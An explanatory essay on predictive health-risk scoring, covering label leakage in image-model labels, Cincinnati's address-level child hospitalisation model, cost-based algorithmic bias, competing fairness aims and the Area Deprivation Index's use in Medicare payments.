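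Tan compared the published floor counts with new ones that models made from photographs alone. The published counts were right for 79 percent of buildings with one or two floors and 97 percent of those with 16 or more. For the taller group, only 47 percent of the new counts fell in the correct range. A person counting from the street would do worse on towers, so the pattern strongly suggests that the model behind the published counts copied the map's figures. Some of the published descriptions name OpenStreetMap as their source.

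The answers Tan treated as correct also came from OpenStreetMap, so the 97 percent measures agreement with the map. If the map is wrong about a tower, the label will probably be wrong too, and the check will count it as correct. Later tests of image models against these labels will partly measure agreement with OpenStreetMap.

Labels made from photographs alone avoid the copying but carry the model's own errors. Suppose a vision-language model's deprivation scores have a squared correlation of 0.6 with true deprivation. A researcher then trains a smaller model to reproduce the scores. This is easier than predicting true deprivation, because the scores depend only on what is in the pictures, so the smaller model might reach 0.9 against its labels. If its copying errors are unrelated to true deprivation, its squared correlation with the truth is

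0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

The smaller model is less accurate than the first, but its published score would be 0.9.

Reuse can also turn the effect of a city's name into a bias about how places look. If the first model marks streets down because the prompt says they are in Nairobi, its labels for Nairobi will be too low. A second model trained on those labels can learn to give low scores to the kinds of buildings and shopfronts common in Nairobi, even if its prompts never name a city. It would then mark down similar streets elsewhere.

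Tan recommends that every data set state what information the labelling model received. That would warn later users about copied records, but it would not show how wrong the labels are. To measure the error, people would have to check a random sample of labels against evidence the model did not use.

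## Cincinnati's address-level scores for child hospitalisation

*Precision risk assessment for pediatric hospitalization using address-level data in Cincinnati, Ohio* (Hartlage, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses hospital admissions to score every residential address in the city for the risk that children there will be hospitalised. Its inputs are property and neighbourhood records instead of images, but a building's price and age reveal its residents' socioeconomic status much as its façade does. Admissions are recorded events, whereas the CDC's disease rates and the labels that vision-language models write are estimates. Admissions are therefore better labels than modelled rates, but they are still a proxy for how much help a child needs. Scoring individual homes also raises privacy problems that scoring tracts does not.

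### How the scores work

Cincinnati has about 65,000 children and one children's hospital, which handles roughly 95 percent of child admissions in the surrounding county. Hartlage and colleagues matched the hospital's admissions from July 2016 to June 2022 to the city's list of residential addresses, where one address can be a house or a whole apartment building. They linked 10,085 admissions to 5,704 of the 77,077 addresses. About 5 percent of all addresses had one admission and 2.4 percent had more than one.

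The model used 30 inputs for each address. Eleven described the property and its immediate surroundings, including the building's age, type and market value, the number of health-related housing code violations (such as those for mould or pests) and the number of violent crimes within 200 metres. The other 19 described the census tract, including its eviction filings. Housing violations and violent crime were the most important inputs, judged by how often the model used them.

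The model was a random forest that averaged the estimates of 1,000 decision trees, each trained on a random half of the addresses. Each tree repeatedly split its addresses by criteria such as whether a building had more than two violations, until only small groups remained. The tree's estimate for an address was the average number of admissions in that address's group.

Hartlage and colleagues tested how well the scores identified addresses with at least one admission and addresses with at least two. Precision was 0.56 for the first task and 0.34 for the second, so about two-thirds of the addresses flagged for repeated admissions had had one or none. Yet the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.98 and 0.99 respectively. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen address with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen address without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives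 1.

Precision can be low even when the AUC is high, because repeated admissions are rare. About 1,850 addresses had them and 75,200 did not. A cut-off that flagged 95 percent of the addresses with repeated admissions and 4.5 percent of those without would flag about 1,760 addresses correctly and 3,390 incorrectly, for a precision of 34 percent.

### Why 0.98 became 0.75

When Hartlage and colleagues compared the scores with admissions in the following year, the AUC fell to 0.75. Most of the drop is probably due to how they measured the earlier figures. The paper describes no held-out test set, so those figures apparently came from scoring the same addresses the model was trained on.

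A random forest does very well on that kind of test because an address's own admissions raise its score. Suppose a tree groups an address that had six admissions with four that had none. The group's average is 1.2, about nine times the city's average of 0.13. The other four addresses change from tree to tree, but every tree trained on the address includes its six admissions in the average used to score it.

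Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*, describe the result as "spikes of probability" around the cases in the training data. They simulated data in which even a perfect model could reach an AUC of only 0.75 or 0.90, yet in most scenarios the forests' median AUC on the training data was between 0.97 and 1. On new data, the forests' AUC was typically only 0.025 below the perfect model's. A near-perfect training score is therefore no evidence that a forest is accurate, and this forest's drop to 0.75 doesn't count against it. Part of the drop also comes from families moving and from chance, which matters more in a single year, when only 1,050 addresses had an admission.

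Hartlage and colleagues could have tested the model fairly on the original six years with almost no extra work. Each tree was trained without half of the addresses, so for any given address, about 500 of the 1,000 trees had not used its data. Scoring each address with only those trees would have kept its own history out of its score.

The number of past admissions at an address, used alone, predicted the following year with an AUC of 0.68. One can work out roughly what this means. If *s* is the share of next year's addresses that had already had an admission, and *f* is the same share among all other addresses (about 7 percent), then a score that only separates "some" from "none" has

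AUC = (s + 1 − f) / 2

Setting this to 0.68 gives an *s* of about 0.43, so more than half of the addresses with an admission the next year had no earlier one. Past counts cannot rank those addresses above the other 71,000 with no earlier admission. The forest can, because it also uses data on buildings and neighbourhoods, which probably explains its advantage of 0.07.

That advantage may have nothing to do with harmful housing. A forest that detects large apartment buildings will predict more admissions there because more children live in them. A stricter comparison would combine past admissions with the number of children at each address. The following-year test also used some future data, since the eviction counts run to June 2024, a year after the test ended. The effect is probably small, because evictions are only one tract-level input.

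### Two targets, two lists

Hartlage and colleagues knew that the first model partly measured where children live, so they built a second one to predict admissions minus births at each address. They used births during the six years because they had no count of the children living there. Dividing admissions by births would have been more natural, but the result would have been undefined for most addresses, which had no births.

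Subtraction gives very different results for large buildings and houses. Hartlage and colleagues linked births to 19,507 addresses, 8,129 of which had more than one birth, so there were at least 27,636 births and at most 0.36 admissions per birth citywide. The table applies the formula to four hypothetical addresses.

| Address | Births | Admissions | Admissions minus births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment building with the city's average rate | 100 | 36 | −64 |
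| Apartment building with twice that rate | 100 | 72 | −28 |
| House where one child was born | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| House whose family moved in with a toddler | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The second building has a serious problem, but its target is far below that of a house where one toddler was hospitalised once. A building gets a positive number only if it has more than one admission per birth, which is nearly three times the city's average. The formula also gives higher values to houses whose children were born elsewhere, which is why Hartlage and colleagues call families' moves a major confounder.

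The two models' lists of the top 2.4 percent of addresses had a Cohen's kappa of 0.43. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for identical lists. Hartlage and colleagues call 0.43 moderate agreement. When two lists each contain a share *p* of all addresses, their overlap is

overlap = kappa × (1 − p) + p

which here is 0.43 × 0.976 + 0.024, or 44 percent. More than half of the addresses on either list are missing from the other, and they are different kinds of buildings.

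| Addresses | Single-family homes (%) |
|---|---|
| All in the city | 70.5 |
| Flagged by both models | 70 |
| Flagged only by the total-admissions model | 30 |
| Flagged only by the birth-adjusted model | 86 |

Higher market value was associated with higher predicted risk in the first model but lower predicted risk in the second, probably because the most valuable properties include large apartment buildings with many children.

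Which list is better depends on its use. A city with ten housing inspectors wants to reach as many children at risk as possible, so it should use total admissions at each address. A doctor assessing one child needs the risk per child, which the second model is meant to estimate but distorts. Hartlage and colleagues suggest much the same division of uses. Both targets also count admissions of every kind, although better housing can prevent an asthma attack but not appendicitis. An inspector would do better with a model of asthma admissions alone.

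### When cost stood in for need

The best-known case of a badly chosen prediction target involved an algorithm that scored patients rather than addresses. American health systems use commercial algorithms to select people for care-management programmes, which give extra help to patients with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of care, and the health system spends less on Black patients than on White patients with the same illnesses because Black patients have less access to care. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

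Cost was a tempting choice because it sums up many kinds of care in one number. It is also in many data sets and needs no cleaning, as Obermeyer told Scientific American in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes, but the one in Hillview sees specialists and costs $10,000 a year, while the one in Millside can't get appointments and costs $6,000. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly and enrols everyone above $8,000 will help only the Hillview patient. Obermeyer's 2024 Senate testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, points out that poor and rural patients are passed over in the same way.

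Testing the scores against costs would have revealed little wrong, because they predicted costs about equally well for both races. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used synthetic data released by the original researchers and converted the cost-based score into a prediction of how many chronic conditions each patient had. The score predicted an average of 1.35 conditions, close to the 1.36 observed, but it underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than White patients'. A model trained on the number of conditions instead of costs reduced that gap to 0.13. These figures come from synthetic records, but they support the original conclusion that the choice of target caused much of the bias.

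Researchers now have good ways to correct such formulas. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (Reitsma, McGuire and Rose, 2025) tested two corrections to a Medicare payment formula on the records of 4.4 million people. Both met fair spending targets for racial and ethnic minorities without worsening the formula's overall fit. Practice has changed more slowly, and in 2024 Obermeyer told the Senate that many of the biased algorithms were still in use.

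A 2024 US federal rule prohibits discrimination through "patient care decision support tools" and requires health organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify where they use these tools. Organisations had to comply by May 2025, although the American College of Radiology reported that the government's plans for enforcement were unclear. A court has since struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but the rest remains in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

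In 2026, however, the federal health department stopped using disparate impact as a test of racial discrimination in the programmes it funds, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). A policy has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, whatever its purpose. The cost algorithm's effect on Black patients is a clear example, whether or not anyone intended it.

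### What the records leave out

Admissions are a better measure of need than costs. If children throughout Cincinnati's county went to hospital at the rate of those in the most affluent quarter of neighbourhoods, they would spend over 30 percent fewer days there, so admissions rise with disadvantage. But admissions also depend on families' access to care. For example, if children in two buildings have equally bad asthma, there might be four admissions from the building where most families have a regular paediatrician and eight from the one where few do. The higher count is a good reason to send a nurse to the second building, but a poor reason to send a housing inspector there first. Admissions can also understate illness if parents who fear the bill or lack a car keep a sick child at home.

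Hartlage and colleagues could not match about 18.5 percent of admissions, roughly 2,300, to a residential address in the city, so these admissions are missing. The paper doesn't break them down by income, but families who move often or stay with relatives seem more likely to have an outdated or incomplete address on file. Suppose Hillview and Millside each had 100 admissions, and matching failed for 10 percent in Hillview and 30 percent in Millside. The model would then learn from 90 admissions in Hillview and 70 in Millside. Comparing the insurance status of matched and unmatched patients would show whether something like this happened.

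Foster children are probably under-represented as well, because the researchers excluded admissions listed at the address of the county agency responsible for them. Hartlage and colleagues describe these children as a high-risk group.

Missing records have made other health models less accurate for poorer children. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a review of American research, describes asthma models whose error rate was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter of children as for better-off ones. This was partly because 41 percent of the poorer children lacked relevant records, compared with 24 percent of the others. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar gap in a model of homelessness in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The model's label was the use of homelessness services, so it missed people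 who slept in cars or on friends' sofas.

The model's inputs also have gaps, because Cincinnati inspects housing only after someone complains. A tenant who fears eviction may put up with mould that a homeowner's neighbour would report, so one building can have five recorded violations while another in equally bad condition has none. Because violations were among the model's most important inputs, the building whose tenants didn't complain would get a lower score. If the city then sent inspectors to the buildings with the highest scores, they would record more violations there, and the next version of the model would score those buildings even higher.

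Crime records may have the opposite effect. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that police and arrests are concentrated in poorer neighbourhoods, which biases crime data. The Cincinnati model used counts of violent incidents instead of arrests, which should reduce this problem, but police records still omit unreported incidents.

Complaints may matter less when better measurements exist. The Chicago model in *Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Predict Childhood Lead Poisoning* used children's blood tests as its label. Past rates of high blood lead were its most important inputs, with importance scores of 0.81 to 1.00, compared with 0.09 for the number of building violations. Lead is an easier case because a blood test measures it directly and old paint or pipes are often the cause, whereas Cincinnati has no comparable test for everything that puts a child in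 hospital.

### What the fairness audit can detect

Hartlage and colleagues checked their models for racial bias by sorting addresses into four equal groups according to the share of White residents in the surrounding census block. They compared sensitivity and specificity (the share of addresses without the outcome that the model leaves unflagged) across these groups. The largest gap was in the birth-adjusted model, where sensitivity for the top 2.4 percent of addresses differed by 0.14 between the groups with the highest and lowest shares of White residents.

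The models generally did worse in the least White group. Suppose each group had 100 addresses that belonged on the list. If a programme using the list missed 10 of them in the Whitest group, it would miss 24 in the least White. Hartlage and colleagues call the gap concerning, although it is below a limit of 0.2 that fairness researchers have borrowed from employment law. The limit is a poor guide here because the employment rule compares how often employers select people from each group and doesn't cover how many children in need a health programme may miss.

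Part of the gap may come from the type of housing. Single-family homes make up 78.1 percent of addresses in the Whitest group and 60.5 percent in the least White, and the records describe each apartment building as a whole, not the individual apartments. Comparing the groups separately for houses and apartment buildings would test this explanation. If the gap disappeared, the remedy would be better records on apartments, but if it remained, the model would be treating similar buildings differently depending on the neighbourhood.

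The audit has larger omissions. It used the training years, when the model's scores partly reflected each address's own history, and Hartlage and colleagues report no comparison by group for the following year. It also did not group addresses by income, so it cannot show whether the models miss more children in poor White areas than in rich ones. (Equal sensitivity would not settle the matter anyway, since fairness measures can conflict.)

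Above all, the audit counts an address as missed only if the records show that it belonged on the list. The model's measured sensitivity does not fall when it misses a sick child whose parents never took her to hospital, or whose admission the researchers could not match. As Modenesi and colleagues put it, an audit against a recorded outcome "cannot detect bias in the outcome itself". They could expose the problem with using costs as the outcome only because the same data also recorded illness. In Cincinnati, a survey of children's health in a random sample of homes could provide that separate measure of illness.

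### When the unit is a home

Scoring each address can greatly reduce the number of inspections. Avondale has one of the highest child hospitalisation rates in Cincinnati, but in three of its tracts the first model flagged only 11.0 to 18.4 percent of addresses at its broader threshold. Inspecting every building there would mean five to nine visits for each flagged address, and would treat all of Avondale as a problem. In *New Research Tool Maps Child Hospitalization Risk at the Address Level*, from Cincinnati Children's, study co-author Cole Brokamp argues that repairs and inspections happen at individual buildings, so the data should be that detailed.

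Hartlage and colleagues also say that the scores protect privacy, because many addresses share the same score and none links back to a patient's records. This is hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.98, which means that the scores rank nearly all addresses with a past admission above nearly all the others. Anyone who sees the scores can therefore make a good guess about which homes had a child in hospital. More than half of the addresses flagged at the broader threshold had at least one admission, compared with 7.4 percent of all addresses. A shared score doesn't protect privacy if every house with that score has had a child in hospital. Scoring each address using only trees that had not learned from it would also help here, because the score would then reveal much less about past admissions at that address.

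Releasing the model would be riskier than releasing the scores. *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues, 2024) showed that an outsider can often reconstruct most of the data used to train a random forest, and sometimes all of it. Adding random noise during training is the standard defence, but *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) found that the only forests fully resistant to its attack were no better than giving every case the same prediction. Neither paper tested a forest like Cincinnati's, but an attacker there would have less to reconstruct, because the property records are public and only the admissions would be unknown.

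A wrong score can harm a family as much as a correct one, so scores can stigmatise people without breaching their privacy. A buyer might avoid a house with a high score, and an insurer might charge more for it. A landlord who blames the tenants' complaints for the score might refuse to renew their lease. Brokamp says people should use the models "to support communities, not to label them". That depends on who gets the scores, so the hospital and the city would need rules to keep the scores from landlords, insurers and the police.

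Address-level scores are easiest to justify for large apartment buildings, where one inspection can help dozens of children and a high score doesn't point to any particular family. For a single-family home, the benefit is smaller and the score comes close to describing one household. This favours the total-admissions model for choosing inspections, because the addresses that only the birth-adjusted model flags are mostly single-family homes.

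When a child is already at the clinic, a doctor can ask about mould, pests and the landlord. *Using Geomarkers and Sociodemographics to Inform Assessment of Caregiver Adversity and Resilience* tried to predict which of 1,272 caregivers had experienced serious adversity or had low resilience, using medical records, data about where they lived and household characteristics. The predictions were poor, and the study concludes that asking caregivers directly may work better.

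## What fairness requires when a map decides who gets health resources

Even with an error-free map, a health department would have to choose what "fair" means, and the same money could go to different places depending on that choice. It might try to help those in greatest need, achieve the greatest gain in health, reach the same share of needy people in every group, or narrow the gap between groups.

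### Four aims, four allocations

Suppose the county has 40 places on a diabetes programme for two neighbourhoods, Millside, where 140 adults have the disease, and Hillview, where 60 do. Of the 40 adults with the most severe disease, 30 live in Millside. The programme prevents a serious complication for one in five participants from Hillview but only one in ten from Millside, where many people work shifts and miss sessions.

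| Aim | Places for Millside | Places for Hillview | Complications prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest need | 30 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Greatest gain | 0 | 40 | 8.0 |
| Equal share of patients | 28 | 12 | 5.2 |
| Narrowest gap | 40 | 0 | 4.0 |

Emergency departments treat the sickest people first, and the reason is easy to explain to those who have to wait. But a health programme does not always help the sickest people most. Someone whose kidneys are already failing, for example, may gain little from classes on diet.

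Aiming for the greatest gain prevents twice as many complications here as giving every place to Millside, but it rewards Hillview for advantages the area already has. Success rates also depend on how the county runs the programme. If evening sessions raised Millside's rate to one in four, the same aim would give Millside all 40 places. An image model is little help in predicting such gains, because it estimates how poor or ill an area is, not how much a programme would improve it.

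Equal shares give every patient the same 20 percent chance of a place, wherever they live. The objection is that patients in one area may be sicker or harder to find, and equal chances don't account for this.

The case for narrowing the gap is strongest where past policy helped create it, as when the Federal Housing Administration refused to insure mortgages in Black districts. But a gap can narrow without anyone getting healthier. If Hillview's diabetes rate rose from 6 to 8 percent, the gap would shrink from 8 points to 6. Allocating resources to narrow the gap would also give Hillview's 60 patients nothing.

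A county can combine aims by maximising gains but giving more weight to those of worse-off people, though it then has to say how much more. In this example, all the places go to Millside if preventing a complication there counts more than twice as much as preventing one in Hillview.

### Equal precision, unequal reach

A larger invented example shows the downside equal shares can have when a tool must first identify which areas have high need. A state has 200 lower-status areas, 80 with high need, and 200 higher-status areas, 20 with high need. Its tool selects 80 of the lower-status areas, including 60 with high need, and 8 of the higher-status areas, including 6 with high need.

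Precision is 75 percent in both groups (60/80 and 6/8), so a selected area is equally likely to be in need in either group. Sensitivity is 75 percent in the lower-status group (60/80) but 30 percent in the higher-status group (6/20). An auditor who looked only at precision would find the tool fair, but it misses 14 of the 20 needy higher-status areas, and people living in those areas would probably disagree.

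The two measures are related by

areas selected = high-need areas × sensitivity / precision

which gives 80 × 0.75/0.75 = 80 for the lower-status group and 20 × 0.30/0.75 = 8 for the other. The imbalance arises easily when a score relies on signs of status. Few prosperous-looking areas get a high score, and those that do are usually in real trouble, so precision holds up while most of the group's needy areas stay below the cut-off.

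Suppose the state has to select 30 higher-status areas to reach 15 of the 20 with high need, or 75 percent, because the next areas on the list are less certain to have high need. That takes 22 more places. If the budget covers only 88 areas, the 22 places must come from the lower-status group, which keeps 58. Even if all 58 had high need, the tool would reach only 72.5 percent of the group's 80 high-need areas. The state therefore cannot reach 75 percent in both groups and has to settle for a lower rate.

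How much lower depends on which areas it drops. Suppose the 17 lowest-ranked selections in the lower-status group include 9 high-need areas, and the next 17 in the higher-status group include 7.

| Rule | Lower-status: selected, high-need reached | Higher-status: selected, high-need reached | Total high-need reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 80, 60 of 80 | 8, 6 of 20 | 66 |
| Equal reach, 110 places | 80, 60 of 80 | 30, 15 of 20 | 75 |
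| Equal reach, 88 places | 63, 51 of 80 | 25, 13 of 20 | 64 |

The budget allows an equal rate of about 64 percent. The total falls by only two areas, but 17 places move from poorer areas to richer ones, which is an odd result for a fairness correction. Equalising reach here works against narrowing the gap. The case for equalising is much stronger when the tool misses more of the disadvantaged group, as Cincinnati's did in the areas with the fewest White residents, because equal reach then also helps narrow the gap.

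A better tool could also avoid the conflict between precision and sensitivity. It could select 20 higher-status areas, 15 of them with high need, and so match the lower-status group on both measures. The groups would still differ in the false-alarm rate, the share of areas without high need that the tool selects anyway. This rate would be 17 percent in the lower-status group (20/120) and 3 percent in the higher-status group (5/180). When need is more common in one group, an imperfect tool cannot equalise all three measures.

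### A neighbourhood score in Medicare payments

The United States already uses a neighbourhood score, the Area Deprivation Index (ADI), to distribute health funding. The ADI ranks block groups nationally by disadvantage, with higher ranks for more deprived places. It is based on records rather than images, but like image-based models, it has difficulty with places whose buildings are worth more than their residents' incomes would suggest.

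According to *Examining the Use of the Area Deprivation Index in Value-Based Care Models* (2023), the index combines 17 variables on income, education, employment and housing, including median family income, the share of people below the federal poverty line, and median home value, rent and mortgage payment. The poverty line is the same in expensive and cheap places, so a family in an expensive city can be above it and still struggle to pay rent.

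Critics object most to how the index combines its inputs. *The development of the community deprivation index* (2024) reports concerns that the ADI does not standardise them, and cites earlier research finding that the result depends mainly on home values. Standardising means subtracting an input's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every input has the same spread. Without this step, an input measured in large numbers can outweigh the others.

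A toy index with two inputs shows the effect. Suppose the average poverty rate is 15 percent with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the average home value is $300,000 with a standard deviation of $200,000. The raw score is the poverty rate minus the home value in thousands of dollars. The standardised score is the same subtraction after each input is converted to standard deviations from its average. Higher scores mean more deprivation.

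| Place | Poverty (%) | Home value | Raw score | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 15 | $300,000 | −285 | 0 |
| City block group | 35 | $700,000 | −665 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Village | 5 | $100,000 | −95 | −1 + 1 = 0 |

On the raw score, the village looks far more deprived than the city block group, although its poverty rate is one-seventh as high. Standardising improves on this by making their scores equal, but a place where 35 percent of people are poor still comes out as average because expensive homes offset poverty in the score.

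Edward Hannan and colleagues make a similar point in the University at Albany's *Study Suggests Common Tool for Measuring Socioeconomic Disparities May be Flawed*. They argue that home value is a poor measure of deprivation even when weighted correctly, since a $200,000 home means something different in New York City than upstate. Rising prices also do little to help residents who cannot move because of work or family. Morid, Tillman and Halperin (2025) built a "balanced" version of the index that standardises its inputs and depends less on housing.

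The Center for Health Disparities Research, which publishes the index, defends it in *The Area Deprivation Index is the most scientifically validated social exposome tool* by pointing to nearly 1,500 peer-reviewed publications that link the ADI to health outcomes. This is good evidence that deprived places, as the index defines them, tend to have worse health. But it doesn't address the critics' objection, because an index that mostly measured home values would also correlate with health across the country, even if it misranked poor blocks in Manhattan. To test the objection, researchers would need to compare health among places with similar poverty but different home values, within and between cities.

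Another criticism of the ADI, that it barely predicts spending, is weaker than it seems because spending is a poor measure of need, as the cost algorithm showed. In Bailey's *Community-Level Social Risk Adjustment Did Not Address Payment Disparities*, a trade report on a study in *JAMA Health Forum*, the ADI explained only 0.02 percent of the variation in spending, but even a good measure of need might predict spending poorly.

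### What remains of the index in 2026

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has used the ADI in at least three schemes for accountable care organisations (ACOs). ACOs are groups of doctors and other providers that take responsibility for a set of patients and can keep part of any savings. Two of the uses have ended.

Medicare gave a bonus on the quality scores of accountable care organizations that served many disadvantaged patients. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) excluded patients without an Area Deprivation Index rank from the calculation (CMS, 2023) and abolished the bonus from 2026 (CMS, 2025).

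Another was in ACO REACH, a trial programme. Medicare measures an ACO's savings against a spending benchmark, so a higher benchmark is worth money to the ACO. REACH raised the monthly benchmark by up to $30 for each patient in the most disadvantaged areas and lowered it by $10 for each patient in better-off ones, according to the Donaghue Foundation's *Seeking a (more) perfect approach to social risk adjustment*. For 2025, REACH replaced the ADI with a new area measure (AJMC, 2024), which the Donaghue Foundation's *What's Working in Value-Based Care* identifies as the Community Deprivation Index.

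REACH closes at the end of 2026, according to CMS's *ACO REACH Improves Healthcare Quality* (2026). Its successor, LEAD, starts in January 2027. CMS's *LEAD Alignment and Financial Methodology Paper* (2026) lists two adjustments to an ACO's historical benchmark, one for regional efficiency and one for prior savings, and neither uses a deprivation index.

Benchmarks start from past spending, so an ACO whose patients got too little care will have a low benchmark. However, LEAD's regional adjustment can restore up to half of the shortfall for ACOs that accept full financial risk.

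The third use continues in the Shared Savings Program, Medicare's main ACO scheme, where new, low-revenue ACOs can receive advance payments to help them start up. eCFR's *Option to receive advance investment payments*, the regulation as of July 16, 2026, provides $250,000 at the outset and up to eight quarterly payments based on each patient's score. CMS's *Advance Investment Payments Guidance* (2026) describes the same method.

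| Patient's score | Payment per quarter |
|---|---|
| 1–24 | $0 |
| 25–34 | $20 |
| 35–44 | $24 |
| 45–54 | $28 |
| 55–64 | $32 |
| 65–74 | $36 |
| 75–84 | $40 |
| 85–100 | $45 |

A patient who has both Medicare and Medicaid (insurance for people on low incomes), or who gets Medicare's low-income drug subsidy, scores 100 regardless of address. Everyone else gets the ADI rank of their block group, or 50 if there isn't enough data to match them to one.

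This design limits the harm from an inaccurate map, because Medicare already identifies many of its poorest patients individually. The index's errors affect poor patients who are not enrolled in either low-income scheme. Suppose two ACOs each have 5,000 patients, the minimum, including 2,000 in a low-income scheme. The first ACO's other 3,000 patients live in block groups ranked 90, so it receives $1.8 million in quarterly payments over two years. The second ACO's other 3,000 live in expensive city block groups ranked 20, so it receives $720,000. If these two groups of 3,000 are equally poor, the index has cost the second ACO $1.08 million in start-up money.

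The city ACO would have been better off with an unknown address than a wrong rank, because an unknown address gets a score of 50, which is worth $28 a quarter, while a rank of 20 is worth nothing.

The sums are advances that CMS recovers from later savings. The scheme is also small. CMS's *Shared Savings Program Fast Facts* (2026) lists 36 participating ACOs, out of 511 in the programme, with 442,315 patients. CMS (2026) proposed changes to the wider programme in July and finalised its 2027 payment rules on November 4, so anyone planning around these amounts should check them against the new text.

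Outsiders could find the problem with the ADI because they knew the index's inputs, and Medicare changed its approach in REACH within a few years. Nobody could have made the same criticism of 4,096 unnamed image features. An image model that treats expensive façades as a sign of low need would repeat the ADI's mistake in a form much harder to detect.

### Race and income as inputs

Area indices differ in whether they include race. ASPE (2022), the planning office of the federal health department, describes a vulnerability index with 29 county measures, including race and ethnicity. The ADI's four domains do not include race or ethnicity.

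The best argument for including race is that the same score can mean different levels of illness in different groups, as it did with the cost algorithm. A model given a patient's race could correct for that, but only if its label measures illness. If the label is cost, the model would predict lower costs for Black patients at the same level of sickness and lower their scores further. A biased label therefore needs to be replaced before anyone debates which inputs to use.

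Race is also a crude guide to any one area's needs, and US courts apply their strictest test when a government distributes benefits by race. Income is easier to justify as an input because it affects health directly and most people accept that poorer people should get public help first. Medicare's advance payments are an example of using individuals' income without a map.

But income or status alone is not enough. In the state with 400 areas, a tool that used only an area's status would pick 88 lower-status areas at random. It would reach about 35 high-need areas instead of 66, none of them in the higher-status group.

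Race can still influence a model that leaves it out, because streets and property records carry much of the same information. A health department therefore needs data on race to audit a tool, even if the tool doesn't use it. Refusing to collect the data would only stop the department from finding out whom the tool misses.

### Needy people outside the selected areas

Reaching 66 of 100 high-need areas can mean reaching far fewer than two-thirds of the people who need treatment, because many of them live elsewhere. Suppose each of the state's 400 areas has 1,000 adults, and 20 percent of adults in high-need areas need treatment, compared with 8 percent in the rest. Then 20,000 adults who need treatment live in the high-need areas and 24,000 live in the other 300.

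The 88 selected areas contain 66 × 200 + 22 × 80 = 14,960 of the people who need treatment, or 34 percent. A perfect tool that selected all 100 high-need areas would still reach only 20,000, or 45 percent, because more than half of the people who need treatment live outside those areas.

This matters less for some services than for others. A map of areas suits cleaner air, safer crossings and a new clinic because they have to go in particular places, but treatment for high blood pressure does not have to be tied to a place. A state could use its map to decide where to send outreach workers while letting any doctor refer a patient from anywhere. People at low-scoring addresses would then get less outreach, but they would not be refused treatment because of where they live.

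### The same score as a subsidy and as a price

A score that directs health resources to a neighbourhood can also raise its residents' insurance premiums. Kita-Wojciechowska and Kidziński (2019), in *Google Street View image of a house predicts car accident risk*, tested whether the appearance of a customer's house predicts car-insurance claims. They took 20,000 policies from an insurer in Poland and looked up each address in Google's street and satellite images. People rated the images by hand for seven features, including the type, age and condition of the house.

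The insurer already had an estimate of each customer's claims, based on the driver, the car, past claims and the postcode area. Kita-Wojciechowska and Kidziński kept that estimate fixed and asked whether the house added anything:

expected claims = insurer's estimate × e^(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here each x is a feature of the house or its surroundings, and a weight b of zero means the feature adds nothing. A weight of 0.18 would raise expected claims by about 20 percent. Five of the seven features had weights significantly different from zero.

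Adding the five variables taken from images of houses raised the Gini coefficient, a measure of how well a model separates high-risk from low-risk customers, from 38.2 to 40.1 percent on average. This gain was roughly a quarter of the gain from the insurer's own variables, which had raised the coefficient from about 30 to 38 percent.

This result is striking, but the data behind it are fragile. Claims occurred at a rate of about 5 percent a year, so the sample contained few of them, and the Gini coefficient of a model with no predictors varied from 20 to 38 percent between resamples. It is reassuring that the house features improved the insurer's model in 18 of 20 trials. But the researchers reduced each significant feature to two categories, and if they chose the groupings after seeing which ones predicted claims, the significance tests are too favourable.

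One of the five features was whether the Street View picture was of good quality, so a driver's premium could depend on how well Google's camera car had photographed the house. The raters agreed least about the residents' wealth, and their guesses about it added nothing significant. The paper does not report which kinds of house had more claims, so it can't show that poorer people would pay more. It warns that house features can stand in for ethnicity or religion, and that customers who give an insurer their address have not necessarily agreed to have their home assessed.

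Suppose people in run-down houses did make 20 percent more claims. A city could use the score to choose streets for safer junctions, which would help the people who live there. An insurer could use the same score to raise a $500 premium to $600. A family paying the higher premium would have $100 less for repairs, and if the house deteriorated, the insurer would raise the premium again after the next photograph. The estimate is equally accurate in both cases, but the insurer's use of it would widen the gap that the city's use would narrow.

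Insurers can reply that someone has to pay for the extra claims, and that equal premiums make low-risk drivers subsidise the rest. This is a serious argument for pricing on mileage or past accidents, which drivers can influence, but a much weaker one for pricing on the age of a rented house.

The change of use also affects which errors do harm. The tool in the 400-area example wrongly selected 20 lower-status areas and 2 higher-status ones. When selection brings help, those 22 areas get something they needed less than others did. If selection brought a surcharge, they would pay for a risk they did not have. That would happen to 17 percent of the lower-status areas without high need (20/120) but only 1 percent of the higher-status ones (2/180), even though the tool's precision is equal for both groups. An agency that approves a score for directing help therefore knows very little about whether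 it would be fair for setting prices, and should forbid that use in its contracts.

### What to measure before using a map

An audit has to begin with the decision the map will inform: which service, how many places and which of the four aims. The auditor can then run the tool at its real cut-off and budget and list who would get help. Without those details, nobody can say whether a sensitivity of 30 percent in higher-status areas is a failure or an acceptable trade-off.

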